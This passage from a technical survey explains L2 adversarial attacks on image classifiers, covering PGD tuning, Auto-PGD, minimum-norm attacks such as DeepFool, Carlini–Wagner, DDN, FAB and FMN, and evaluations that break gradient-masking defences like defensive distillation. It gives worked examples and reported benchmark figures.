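The result matches the nearest permitted point because minimising the distance subject to a limit on length splits into a separate problem for each pixel, and the solution multiplies every change by one common factor, no greater than 1, and then clips. Rauber and Bethge developed their method for perturbations of a controlled size, such as random noise, but with η capped at 1 it also gives PGD an exact projection that takes about as much computation as a sort.

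### Step size, momentum and restarts

If the loss were exactly linear, the best perturbation would point along a fixed gradient, and PGD would only have to rotate δ to align with it. Once δ is nearly aligned, each step of size α multiplies the misaligned part by ε/(ε + α). That factor is 0.91 for α = ε/10, 0.80 for α = ε/4 and 0.33 for α = 2ε, so a hundred steps are more than enough at any of these sizes. A step size of ε/100 would be risky, because a hundred such steps cover a total distance of only ε, and a random start can lie almost 2ε from the best point.

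Croce and Hein tested those three step sizes on the six L2-trained models from their comparison of losses, five for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and one for ImageNet at radius 3. Each attack used 100 steps and five restarts. They also tried adding momentum, which smooths a zigzagging path by carrying part of each move into the next. The table gives robust accuracy under the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the five CIFAR-10 models.

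| Step size | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, momentum | ImageNet, plain | ImageNet, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 69.19% | 69.19% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| ε/4 | 69.16% | 69.15% | 31.6% | 31.5% |
| 2ε | 69.13% | 69.12% | 31.6% | 31.6% |

The six settings give nearly the same robust accuracy on any single CIFAR-10 model, with at most 0.21 percentage points between the best and the worst. Adding momentum at a given step size never lowered it by more than 0.08 points.

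The norm seems to explain part of this stability. Croce and Hein attacked four models released by one research group, one for each norm on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, results across the six settings varied by 0.11 points in the L2 norm and 1.45 in the L-infinity norm. On ImageNet, they varied by 0.4 and 2.6 points. In both L-infinity cases, the outlier was the plain attack with a step size of 2ε, as one would expect, since sign steps of that size cannot converge.

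All six L2 models were trained with some form of adversarial training, which uses attacks like this one to generate its examples. Some of the L-infinity defences in the same study had distorted gradients, and for those the choice of step size changed robust accuracy by ten points or more. These results don't guarantee that a new L2 defence would be as insensitive to step size as these six models.

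A restart repeats the whole run from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run changes its label. In a ball with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface. For CIFAR-10, half of it is in the outermost 0.02% of the radius, so a uniformly random starting perturbation already has almost the full length ε. Like other random noise, this perturbation rarely changes the label by itself, but starting from it can lead to an adversarial example that other runs missed.

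The two-pixel example shows how, if the 0.4b term is dropped and the constant is −0.2:

M = −0.2 + 0.3a + b².

The gradient is now (0.3, 2b). A search that starts at the original image has b = 0, so it never changes the second pixel and ends at (0.5, 0) with a margin of −0.05. The ball also contains (0.15, 0.48), where the margin is about +0.07. A search from a random start with any nonzero b will move toward that point or its mirror image.

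Such traps appear to be rare on the six L2 models. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD, their automatic version of the attack, with cross-entropy loss, both as a single run and with five restarts. The restarts lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05 points on the CIFAR-10 models and not at all on the ImageNet model. Attacking one wrong class at a time lowered it far more on the same models, though that attack also used a different loss.

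Running an attack for more steps raises the loss more than it raises the number of misclassified images. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD well past its usual limit of 100 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. For many of these images, the attack reached its highest loss only after step 100. But a higher loss does not necessarily mean a wrong label. In the L-infinity norm, Doldo and colleagues found that most of the images PGD could break took relatively few steps, while a few took thousands. For an undefended ImageNet network, the median was three steps.

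### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the evaluator chooses only the number of steps. They saw three weaknesses in ordinary PGD: its step size is fixed, its behaviour doesn't depend on how many steps it has left, and it doesn't react when the loss stops rising.

Write x_k for the image after k steps, η for the current step size and P for the operation that returns a point to the permitted region. Each update first takes an ordinary step and then mixes in the previous move:

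z = P(x_k + η g/‖g‖₂)

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1})).

The new step gets a weight of 0.75 and the previous move a weight of 0.25. The first update is an ordinary step because there is no previous move.

The step size starts at 2ε, the diameter of the ball, which lets the early search cross the whole region. At certain checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

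- fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to start them from the best point known.

The second condition detects a failure that the first misses. Suppose the search keeps repeating a cycle in which the loss rises three times and then drops back to where it began. Exactly 75% of the updates raise the loss, so the first condition never applies. But the highest loss stops rising after the first cycle, and the second condition then halves the step size.

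The spacing of the checkpoints depends on the total number of steps. The first interval is 22% of the total, which gives the search time to explore. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD keeps its initial step size at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 updates raised the loss. If it halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the last few steps are ε/64 long, or about 0.008 at a radius of 0.5.

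On the L2-trained models, this schedule does about as well as a good fixed step size. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD leaves an average robust accuracy of 69.11% on the five CIFAR-10 models and 31.5% on the ImageNet model, against 69.12% and 31.5% for the best fixed settings. Croce and Hein also tested the margin and ratio losses, for 18 comparisons in all. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six fixed settings in six comparisons, tied in seven and lost in five. The gap never exceeded 0.05 percentage points, or five of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

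Auto-PGD's advantage was larger in the L-infinity norm. With cross-entropy, it beat all six fixed settings on 32 of 43 models, and average robust accuracy was 0.84 points lower than under the best single fixed setting. Even in that norm the result depends on the test, since Doldo and colleagues found that Auto-PGD often did no better than a fixed step size. For L2 evaluation, its main benefit is that it removes the need to choose a step size, so nobody can pick one that makes a defence look good.

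Liu and colleagues measured a somewhat larger benefit under L2. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity perturbations, and Auto-PGD's success rate was 0.35 percentage points higher than ordinary PGD's at radius 0.5 and 0.83 points higher at radius 1.0. But they gave Auto-PGD ten runs of 50 steps and ordinary PGD 500 steps with a fixed step size, so some of the gain may come from the restarts.

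### Changing the loss during the search

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) keeps the projected steps but changes the loss as the search proceeds. The first stage only lowers the probability of the correct class. Each later stage starts where the previous one ended and widens the gap between the highest probability among the wrong classes and the probability of the correct class. It also lowers the probability of one competing class, first the one with the second-highest probability, then the third, and so on. With 500 steps, SDM runs four cycles of five 25-step stages.

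At an L2 radius of 1.0, SDM broke 74.75% of images on average across twelve ResNet-34 models, 5.44 points more than Auto-PGD. The gain depended heavily on how the model was trained. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.69 points for standard adversarial training (72.64% against 71.95%) and 5.97 points for a variant called MART (68.02% against 62.05%).

The loss probably accounts for most of this. In the L-infinity norm, Auto-PGD broke 49.37% of images on the MART model and SDM broke 54.43%. AutoAttack broke 55.10% with an ensemble that includes Auto-PGD, but run with the ratio loss and against one wrong class at a time. SDM comes close to that result with 15% to 20% of the computation, which makes it attractive as a quick test.

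SDM does best at small radii. In Liu and colleagues' results for the standard adversarially trained models, SDM is ahead of Auto-PGD at a radius of 0.5, by 1.31 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.09 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Auto-PGD is ahead from radius 1.5 upward on CIFAR-10 and from 2.0 upward on CIFAR-100, by at most 0.53 points. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe SDM as the strongest of the attacks they compared at every radius.

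## Searching for the smallest perturbation

A fixed-radius attack only has to keep the perturbation inside a ball, which it can do simply by rescaling it. A minimum-norm attack has to shorten the perturbation while keeping the image misclassified, and no simple formula gives the nearest misclassified image. Shortening the perturbation tends to restore the correct label, while moving the image toward a wrong label tends to lengthen the perturbation. The attacks below differ mainly in how they balance the two.

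### Putting a price on distance

Szegedy and colleagues turned the problem into one without a misclassification constraint. For a chosen wrong class t, they minimised

c‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, t)

over all valid images, where the loss is low when the network assigns class t. They used L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients, in a version that keeps every pixel value in its range. An outer search then looked for a good value of c.

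The linear classifier worked by hand earlier shows why c needs a search. Its score starts at 1.0 and falls by 5 for each unit of distance toward the boundary, which is 0.2 away. Most later attacks put the weight on the loss instead of the distance, so suppose an attack minimises the squared distance plus c times the score:

t² + c(1 − 5t),

where t is the distance moved. The minimum is at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.04 the search stops halfway to the boundary and fails. With c = 0.16 it succeeds, but with a perturbation of 0.4, twice as long as necessary. Only c = 0.08 gives the right answer, and a different image or network would need a different value.

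Szegedy and colleagues found close adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. Some of the examples also caused errors in other networks. Perturbations made for one digit classifier, with an average L2 norm of 1.8, made a smaller one misclassify 20.3% of images, whereas Gaussian noise with a norm of 2.8 caused no errors.

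The method was slow, though, and gave only approximate minima. The penalised problem has an exact solution when the loss is convex, but a neural network's loss generally isn't.

### Stepping to the linearised boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoided the weight altogether. At each step, DeepFool treats the network as linear and applies the exact solution for a linear classifier, with gradients in place of weights. Write x_i for the current image and y for the label the network gave the original. DeepFool uses the distance formula for several classes given earlier to find the wrong class l whose estimated boundary is nearest, and moves straight to that boundary:

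r_i = |f_l(x_i) − f_y(x_i)| / ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_y(x_i)‖₂² · (∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_y(x_i)).

DeepFool repeats this step until the label changes. The search often converges to a point on the boundary, so DeepFool then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. With two classes, the iteration is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function of many variables.

DeepFool finds the exact minimum in one step for a linear classifier, but it has no such guarantee for other classifiers. The two-pixel example from the discussion of projected gradient descent shows how it can return a perturbation longer than the minimum. Both pixel values are 0.4, the perturbation is (a, b), and the margin loss is M = −0.45 + 0.3a + 0.4b + b². The nearest boundary point is at about (0.106, 0.477), a distance of 0.489. At the original image the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, so DeepFool estimates the distance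 as 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 and steps to (0.54, 0.72). Clipping the second pixel to 1 reduces the perturbation to (0.54, 0.60). The classifier mislabels the resulting image, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation of length 0.81.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on two networks each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and reported the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to the image's. On the NIN network for CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.023 for DeepFool, 0.024 for the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues, and 0.12 for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took about a second per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50. On the two ImageNet networks, perturbations with average ratios of 0.0027 and 0.0019 were enough to change the predicted class.

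They also showed how a poor estimate of the smallest perturbation can mislead. They trained NIN further on fast-gradient-sign examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. The fast gradient sign measurements exaggerated the effect of the training and did not show a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to a weighted sum and made each part of it work better. Their L2 attack searches over a list of unrestricted numbers w, one per pixel value, and minimises

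‖½(tanh w + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh w + 1)).

This is the tanh substitution from Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives, and it removes the need for clipping. They used Adam, an optimiser that carries momentum from step to step, and clipping the image between steps would disrupt it because the momentum doesn't account for the change. A completely black or white pixel would correspond to an infinite w, so they scale the function very slightly to keep w finite.

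For a target class t, with z_c again the logit of class c, the second term is

f = max( max_{c≠t} z_c − z_t, −κ ).

They stated the attack only in this targeted form. For an untargeted attack, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, give the modified term

f = max( z_y − max_{c≠y} z_c, −κ ),

which is the negative of the margin loss with a floor at −κ. The alternative is the class-by-class search described earlier, keeping the shortest perturbation.

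The number κ sets how confident the misclassification must be. With κ = 0, f stops falling as soon as the label changes, and after that only the distance term matters. In the linear example, the objective becomes t² + c·max(1 − 5t, 0). Its minimum is at t = 0.2 for every c of 0.08 or more, so an overly large c no longer pushes the perturbation past the boundary. With κ = 0.5, the search would continue to t = 0.3, where the wrong class leads by 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to find minimum distances and larger values to make examples that also fool other networks.

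A large c still lengthens the perturbation on a real network, because the path to the boundary isn't straight and the first steps lower f as quickly as possible, whatever the distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failed run and lowering it after a successful one. The smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best over all c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

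To avoid poor local minima, the attack also starts the descent from several random points in a ball around the original input. The ball's radius is the length of the shortest perturbation found so far.

The attack treats pixel values as continuous, so Carlini and Wagner round each one to the nearest brightness step afterwards. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, a greedy search changes one value at a time until it is, and this search never failed in their tests. Rounding matters little for large perturbations, but theirs were small. On an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values, the average perturbation had length 0.32. A perturbation of that length spread evenly over all the values would change each by about 0.16 of a brightness step, and rounding would erase it. A stored image at that distance can differ from the original in at most about 6,700 values, because each changed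 value must move by at least one whole step.

Carlini and Wagner tested their L2 attack on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. For each image, they targeted every wrong class (or 100 random ones on ImageNet) and kept the smallest perturbation. The attack always succeeded, with a mean L2 distance of 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 2.11, 0.85 and 0.91 for their implementation of DeepFool. It also found adversarial examples for defensively distilled networks, which earlier attacks had failed to break.

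Carlini and Wagner put their attack at 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks. Rony and colleagues ran it on MNIST with nine rounds of search for c and up to 10,000 steps in each, and counted an average of 54,007 gradient computations, even though rounds could stop early.

### Moving the radius instead of the weight

Rony and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack's best weight c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and tended to be higher for adversarially trained networks. No single value could work for all images, and a search limited to 100 steps in total has little chance of finding a good one for each.

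Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no weight. The gradient decides only the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule decides its length:

1. Start at the original image with a radius ε of 1.
2. Check the label at the current point. If it is wrong, multiply ε by 0.95. If it is right, multiply ε by 1.05.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current point and take a step of length α along it.
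4. Rescale the whole perturbation so that its length is exactly ε, stretching it if it is too short.
5. Clip the pixel values to their valid range and round them to the 256 permitted levels.
6. Go back to the second step until the steps run out, then return the shortest successful perturbation.

The step size α falls smoothly from 1 to 0.01 over the run. The fourth step can stretch a perturbation as well as shorten it, whereas ordinary PGD only shortens perturbations that leave the ball.

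The table traces DDN on the two-pixel example, where the true minimum distance is 0.489. To keep the trace short, we start the radius at 0.5, hold α at 0.3 and skip rounding. With only two classes, the cross-entropy gradient has the same direction as the margin gradient.

| Step | Label before the step | New radius | New perturbation | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.525 | (0.315, 0.420) | −0.011 |
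| 2 | right | 0.551 | (0.263, 0.485) | +0.058 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.524 | (0.203, 0.483) | +0.037 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.498 | (0.162, 0.470) | +0.008 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.473 | (0.135, 0.453) | −0.023 |
| 6 | right | 0.496 | (0.130, 0.479) | +0.010 |

The radius falls to 0.473, where it is too small for the attack to succeed, and then grows back to 0.496. The attack then alternates between success and failure. Each pair of updates multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful perturbation is 0.25% shorter than the last. Meanwhile, the perturbation keeps turning toward the best direction.

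The factor is 0.95 because image files store pixel values in discrete brightness steps. The smallest possible change is one step in one value, a distance of 1/255. Starting from a radius of 1, a hundred reductions of 5% bring ε down to about 0.006, which is just small enough to find such a change after rounding.

Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, using the Carlini–Wagner architectures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and an Inception network for ImageNet. The table gives the mean L2 distance over successful attacks.

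| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, up to 100 steps | 1.97 | 0.180 | 0.380 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 rounds of up to 10,000 steps | 1.40 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46 | 0.150 | 0.383 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.42 | 0.148 | 0.362 |

With 100 gradients per image, DDN's mean distance was no more than 5% longer than the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST and shorter on the other two datasets. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took about ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours. When Rony and colleagues limited Carlini–Wagner to 100 steps, its mean distances were longer than DDN's on every dataset. DDN therefore replaced Carlini–Wagner as the practical choice for L2.

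DeepFool does better in this comparison than its reputation suggests. Carlini and Wagner had reported that its distance on CIFAR-10 was five times that of their own attack, but here the difference is about 16% on the same architecture. Their reimplementation of DeepFool may explain the discrepancy. On ImageNet, DeepFool even beat the single untargeted Carlini–Wagner run, which was probably weaker than the original test with 100 target classes. Its median distance there was 0.266, lower than the 0.319 that DDN reached after 1,000 steps. This may be partly because DDN rounds the image at every step, which hurts the result most when a small perturbation covers many pixels.

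DeepFool performs poorly on harder targets. It failed on about a quarter of the images for the undefended MNIST network. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 1.49, compared with 0.69 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.67 for DDN. Taking the smallest of the three perturbations for each image lowered the mean to 0.66, so Carlini–Wagner and DDN each failed to find the smallest perturbation for some images.

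### Using the distance to the boundary

DDN checks only whether the label is right or wrong. The logits and their gradient also give an estimate of the distance to the boundary. DeepFool uses this estimate, and two later attacks use it in different ways.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, an attack that corrects DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the original image. Like DeepFool, FAB linearises the network at the current point and picks the nearest class boundary. It then projects both the current point and the original image onto that boundary and takes a weighted average of the two projections as the next point.

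In the two-pixel example, suppose FAB is at DeepFool's final point and moves a tenth of the way back toward the original image, to (0.486, 0.540). The boundary linearised there is 0.135 away from this new point. Projecting the new point onto it gives (0.459, 0.408), which is 0.614 from the original. Projecting the original onto the same boundary gives (0.098, 0.481), which is 0.491 from the original, almost the true minimum.

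FAB nevertheless gives the original's projection a weight of at most 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The linear approximation holds near the current point, and the original image may be too far away for it to be reliable. With the full weight of 0.1, the next point in the example is (0.423, 0.415), at a distance of 0.593. The exact weight is

α = min( ‖δ_i‖ / (‖δ_i‖ + ‖δ_orig‖), α_max ),

where δ_i and δ_orig are the moves that take the current point and the original to the boundary. As the current point gets closer to the boundary, α shrinks and the search stays where it is.

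FAB has three further refinements:

- It stretches both moves by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which helps it cross the boundary.
- After each success it moves 10% of the way back to the original and continues, whereas DeepFool stops.
- At the end it searches the line between the original and the best adversarial example for a closer crossing, which takes three extra forward passes.

The projections respect the pixel limits exactly, and computing each one takes about as much work as sorting the pixel values. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result, because the constant cancels in the distance estimate. The main drawback is that the standard version needs the gradient of every class's logit at every step. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein give a version that targets one likely wrong class per run but still accepts any wrong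 label.

Croce and Hein tested FAB on an undefended, an L-infinity-trained and an L2-trained network for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced form of ImageNet. With 100 restarts of 100 steps, FAB's mean L2 distances on the three CIFAR-10 networks were 0.21, 0.73 and 0.70. The Carlini–Wagner attack's were 0.21, 0.74 and 0.71, and DeepFool's were 0.28, 0.96 and 0.91. The largest gap was on the L-infinity-trained MNIST network, where the mean distance was 1.12 for FAB and 1.76 for Carlini–Wagner. On the reduced ImageNet, PGD did slightly better than FAB at fixed L2 radii. Averaged over three networks and five radii each, robust accuracy was 31.75% under PGD and 33.24% under FAB. Croce and Hein later made FAB part of the AutoAttack ensemble.

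Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, used the distance estimate to set the radius in a DDN-style search. Until their attack, FMN, finds its first adversarial example, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖₂ + L/‖∇L‖₂,

where L is the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one. In the two-pixel example this gives 0.9 at the first step. That is too large, but an overestimate does little damage because FMN shrinks the radius after a success.

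From the first success onward, FMN multiplies the radius by 1 − γ or 1 + γ as DDN does, but γ decays toward zero during the run, so the swings around the boundary shrink instead of staying at 5%. After a success, FMN caps the radius at the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far. It replaces the cross-entropy with the logit difference. It also doesn't stretch perturbations that are shorter than the radius, which lets the method work in norms other than L2, where stretching interferes with the search.

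Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset, with about 1,000 forward passes per run. The table gives the median L2 distance on six of their seven networks when each attack uses one setting for all images.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | FAB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.63 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, L-infinity training | 5.15 | 1.59 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
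| MNIST, DDN training | 3.71 | 2.81 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training with extra data | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN training | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack had only 250 steps per round here, far fewer than it was designed for. On the seventh network, an MNIST model trained for provable robustness, DDN's median was 1.15, FMN's was 1.56 and FAB's was 16.30. Across all seven networks, DDN and FMN performed about equally well, each doing better on three and tying on one.

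FMN looks stronger if only the best run is counted for each image, out of the 10 or more that Pintor and colleagues made with different settings and starting points. Its median perturbation is then the shortest on five of the seven networks and tied for shortest on a sixth. But that comparison takes at least ten times the computation, and Pintor and colleagues describe FMN's L2 results as comparable to those of the best existing attacks. FMN's larger gains were in other norms.

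They also compared FMN with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks, at an L2 radius of 0.15 and with 1,000 queries each. FMN found adversarial examples for 65.8% and 66.2% of the images, and PGD for 61.7% and 61.4%. A minimum-norm attack can thus match or beat a fixed-radius attack at finding adversarial examples within a given radius.

### Adjusting the weight during the search

The remaining approach keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weight during the search. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier, and optimisation theory has standard rules for updating it. The weight on misclassification goes up while the image still has the right label and goes down once the label is wrong, so that the search then gives more priority to reducing the distance.

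In the linear example, the attack minimises t² + λ(1 − 5t) for a weight λ, which gives t = 2.5λ. Suppose the update rule then adds 0.04 times the remaining score, 1 − 5t, to the weight. Starting from λ = 0, the next four weights are 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.075, which give distances of 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875. Each update halves the gap between the weight and its correct value, 0.08, without restarting the descent. The Carlini–Wagner attack would run a whole descent for each weight it tries.

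*PDPGD* (2021) describes this as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to make the weighted sum small, and the other changes the weight to make it large. Both move at every step, so the attack corrects the weight before the perturbation has settled. The version for the L2 norm, primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), uses ordinary gradient steps. The full PDPGD adds a special step for norms with sharp corners, such as L-infinity.

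*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) starts from a related method, which adds an extra penalty for violating the constraint to make the search more stable. The textbook version alternates between running a full descent with the weight fixed and updating the weight, which was too slow to compete with existing attacks. The modified attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the weight together, without waiting for each descent to converge. It also smooths the weight with a moving average, so that one step across the boundary doesn't change it too abruptly, and adapts the step size to the distance measure. Because ALMA makes few assumptions about that measure, it also works with measures of visual similarity that have no simple projection.

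The most recent evidence favours these two attacks for L2. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles by repeatedly adding whichever attack, or extra computing time for an attack, most improved the results per query across 17 robust networks. Their L2 pool contained DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its radius much as FMN does. At every budget, the ensemble included ALMA, PDGD and the new Auto-PGD, but not DDN or FMN. In the smallest ensemble, limited to 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, ALMA got 1,000 passes, PDGD 1,400 and Auto-PGD 1,600. These results don't rank DDN and FMN individually, because a strong attack can be left out if it finds the same perturbations as the others.

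## When an attack fails but the classifier is not robust

The attacks described so far all follow gradients. If a classifier's gradients are useless, these attacks can fail even though the ball around each image is full of adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes:

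- The gradient may be missing or wrong, because the classifier includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- The classifier may make random choices each time it runs, so that a single gradient reflects only one draw.
- The classifier may run a long internal computation. A chain of 100 steps that each halve the gradient shrinks it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

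Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case is older. Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015 as a way to make any classifier more robust. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

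p_c = exp(z_c/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image at that temperature. An image of a 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
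4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

The softer labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie, but the change of temperature made the logits much larger. During training, the loss depends only on z/T, so the network has to make its logits T times larger to produce the same probabilities. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. At that size, the softmax probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1 and the cross-entropy gradient usually rounds to zero, as in the earlier example of scaled logits.

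Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The attack was targeted and was designed to change as few pixels as possible, so the figure does not measure L2 robustness. It also used gradients from the softmax outputs, which had saturated. Another version used the logits but also failed, because it weighted all logit changes equally. Moving a logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities, and distillation makes such irrelevant changes much larger.

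Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the first, small repair to the attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On handwritten digits, these changes raised the attack's success rate against the distilled network from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36 pixels changed. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on only 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels. Distillation had not made the network any harder to attack, although the comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

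Their L2 attack, described earlier, never uses the softmax. It succeeded on 100% of images. The table shows the mean L2 distances it needed.

| Target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong class | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random wrong class | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest wrong class | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

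Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That seems a little strong for CIFAR-10, where the distance to the easiest wrong class doubled. Distillation may have helped slightly, or the attack may have done worse on the larger logits, since the distances are only upper bounds. Either way, the mean distance of 0.36 is below the usual radius of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation between temperature and distance (−0.05), although the older attack's success rate had fallen steadily as the temperature rose.

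They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They used a high κ, the confidence setting described earlier, to attack an ordinary network and make examples that would transfer (fool other networks too). At κ = 40, almost all of these examples fooled the distilled network.

The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T, and they could not explain why.

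### Steps with no useful derivative

Many defences clean up an image before classifying it. If the cleaning step is g and the classifier is f, the defended classifier computes f(g(x)). An attack needs the derivative of g, which may not exist or may be zero almost everywhere.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real g when it computes the classifier's output, but replaces g with a similar, differentiable function when it computes the gradient. A cleaning step should leave a normal image nearly unchanged, so the replacement is often the identity function. The approximate gradient is then the gradient of f at the cleaned image g(x).

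Suppose an image has a single pixel with value 0.40, and g rounds it to the nearest of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The margin loss is g(x) − 0.5, so the label is wrong when the rounded value is above 0.5. At 0.40 the rounded value is 1/3 and the label is right. A small change to the pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack never moves. BPDA treats the derivative of g as 1, so it pushes the pixel upward. Just past 0.5, the rounded value jumps to 2/3 and the label is wrong, so there is an adversarial example just over 0.1 from the original image.

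Two of the nine ICLR defences made claims about L2 perturbations. Guo and colleagues transformed ImageNet images in five ways, including JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. Their best defences kept more than 60% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA for the non-differentiable transformations and averaged over the random ones. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though the attack was targeted. (They give perturbation sizes as per-pixel averages, and the numbers for this defence differ between their table and text, so it isn't clear what radius ε they correspond to.)

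The other L2 defence, Defense-GAN, replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce, which it finds through a long search. Because differentiating through that search would be impractical, Athalye and colleagues instead searched over the generator's inputs, so that every candidate was already an image the generator could produce. They found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged, but the real search is imperfect and altered them enough to undo many of the attacks. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time and left an accuracy of 55%, which made Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partly.

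BPDA works only if the replacement is close to the real function. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluates a defence that counts how many attack steps an image needs before its label changes. The defence's designers had applied BPDA to a loss with four separate terms. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA in this way, as a general tool for any function without a derivative. They broke the defence with a simple binary search along the line between the original image and a confidently misclassified one.

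### Averaging over randomness

If a classifier makes random choices r each time it runs, a single gradient may say more about r than about the image. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over n independent draws at every step:

∇E_r[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(f_{rᵢ}(x), y).

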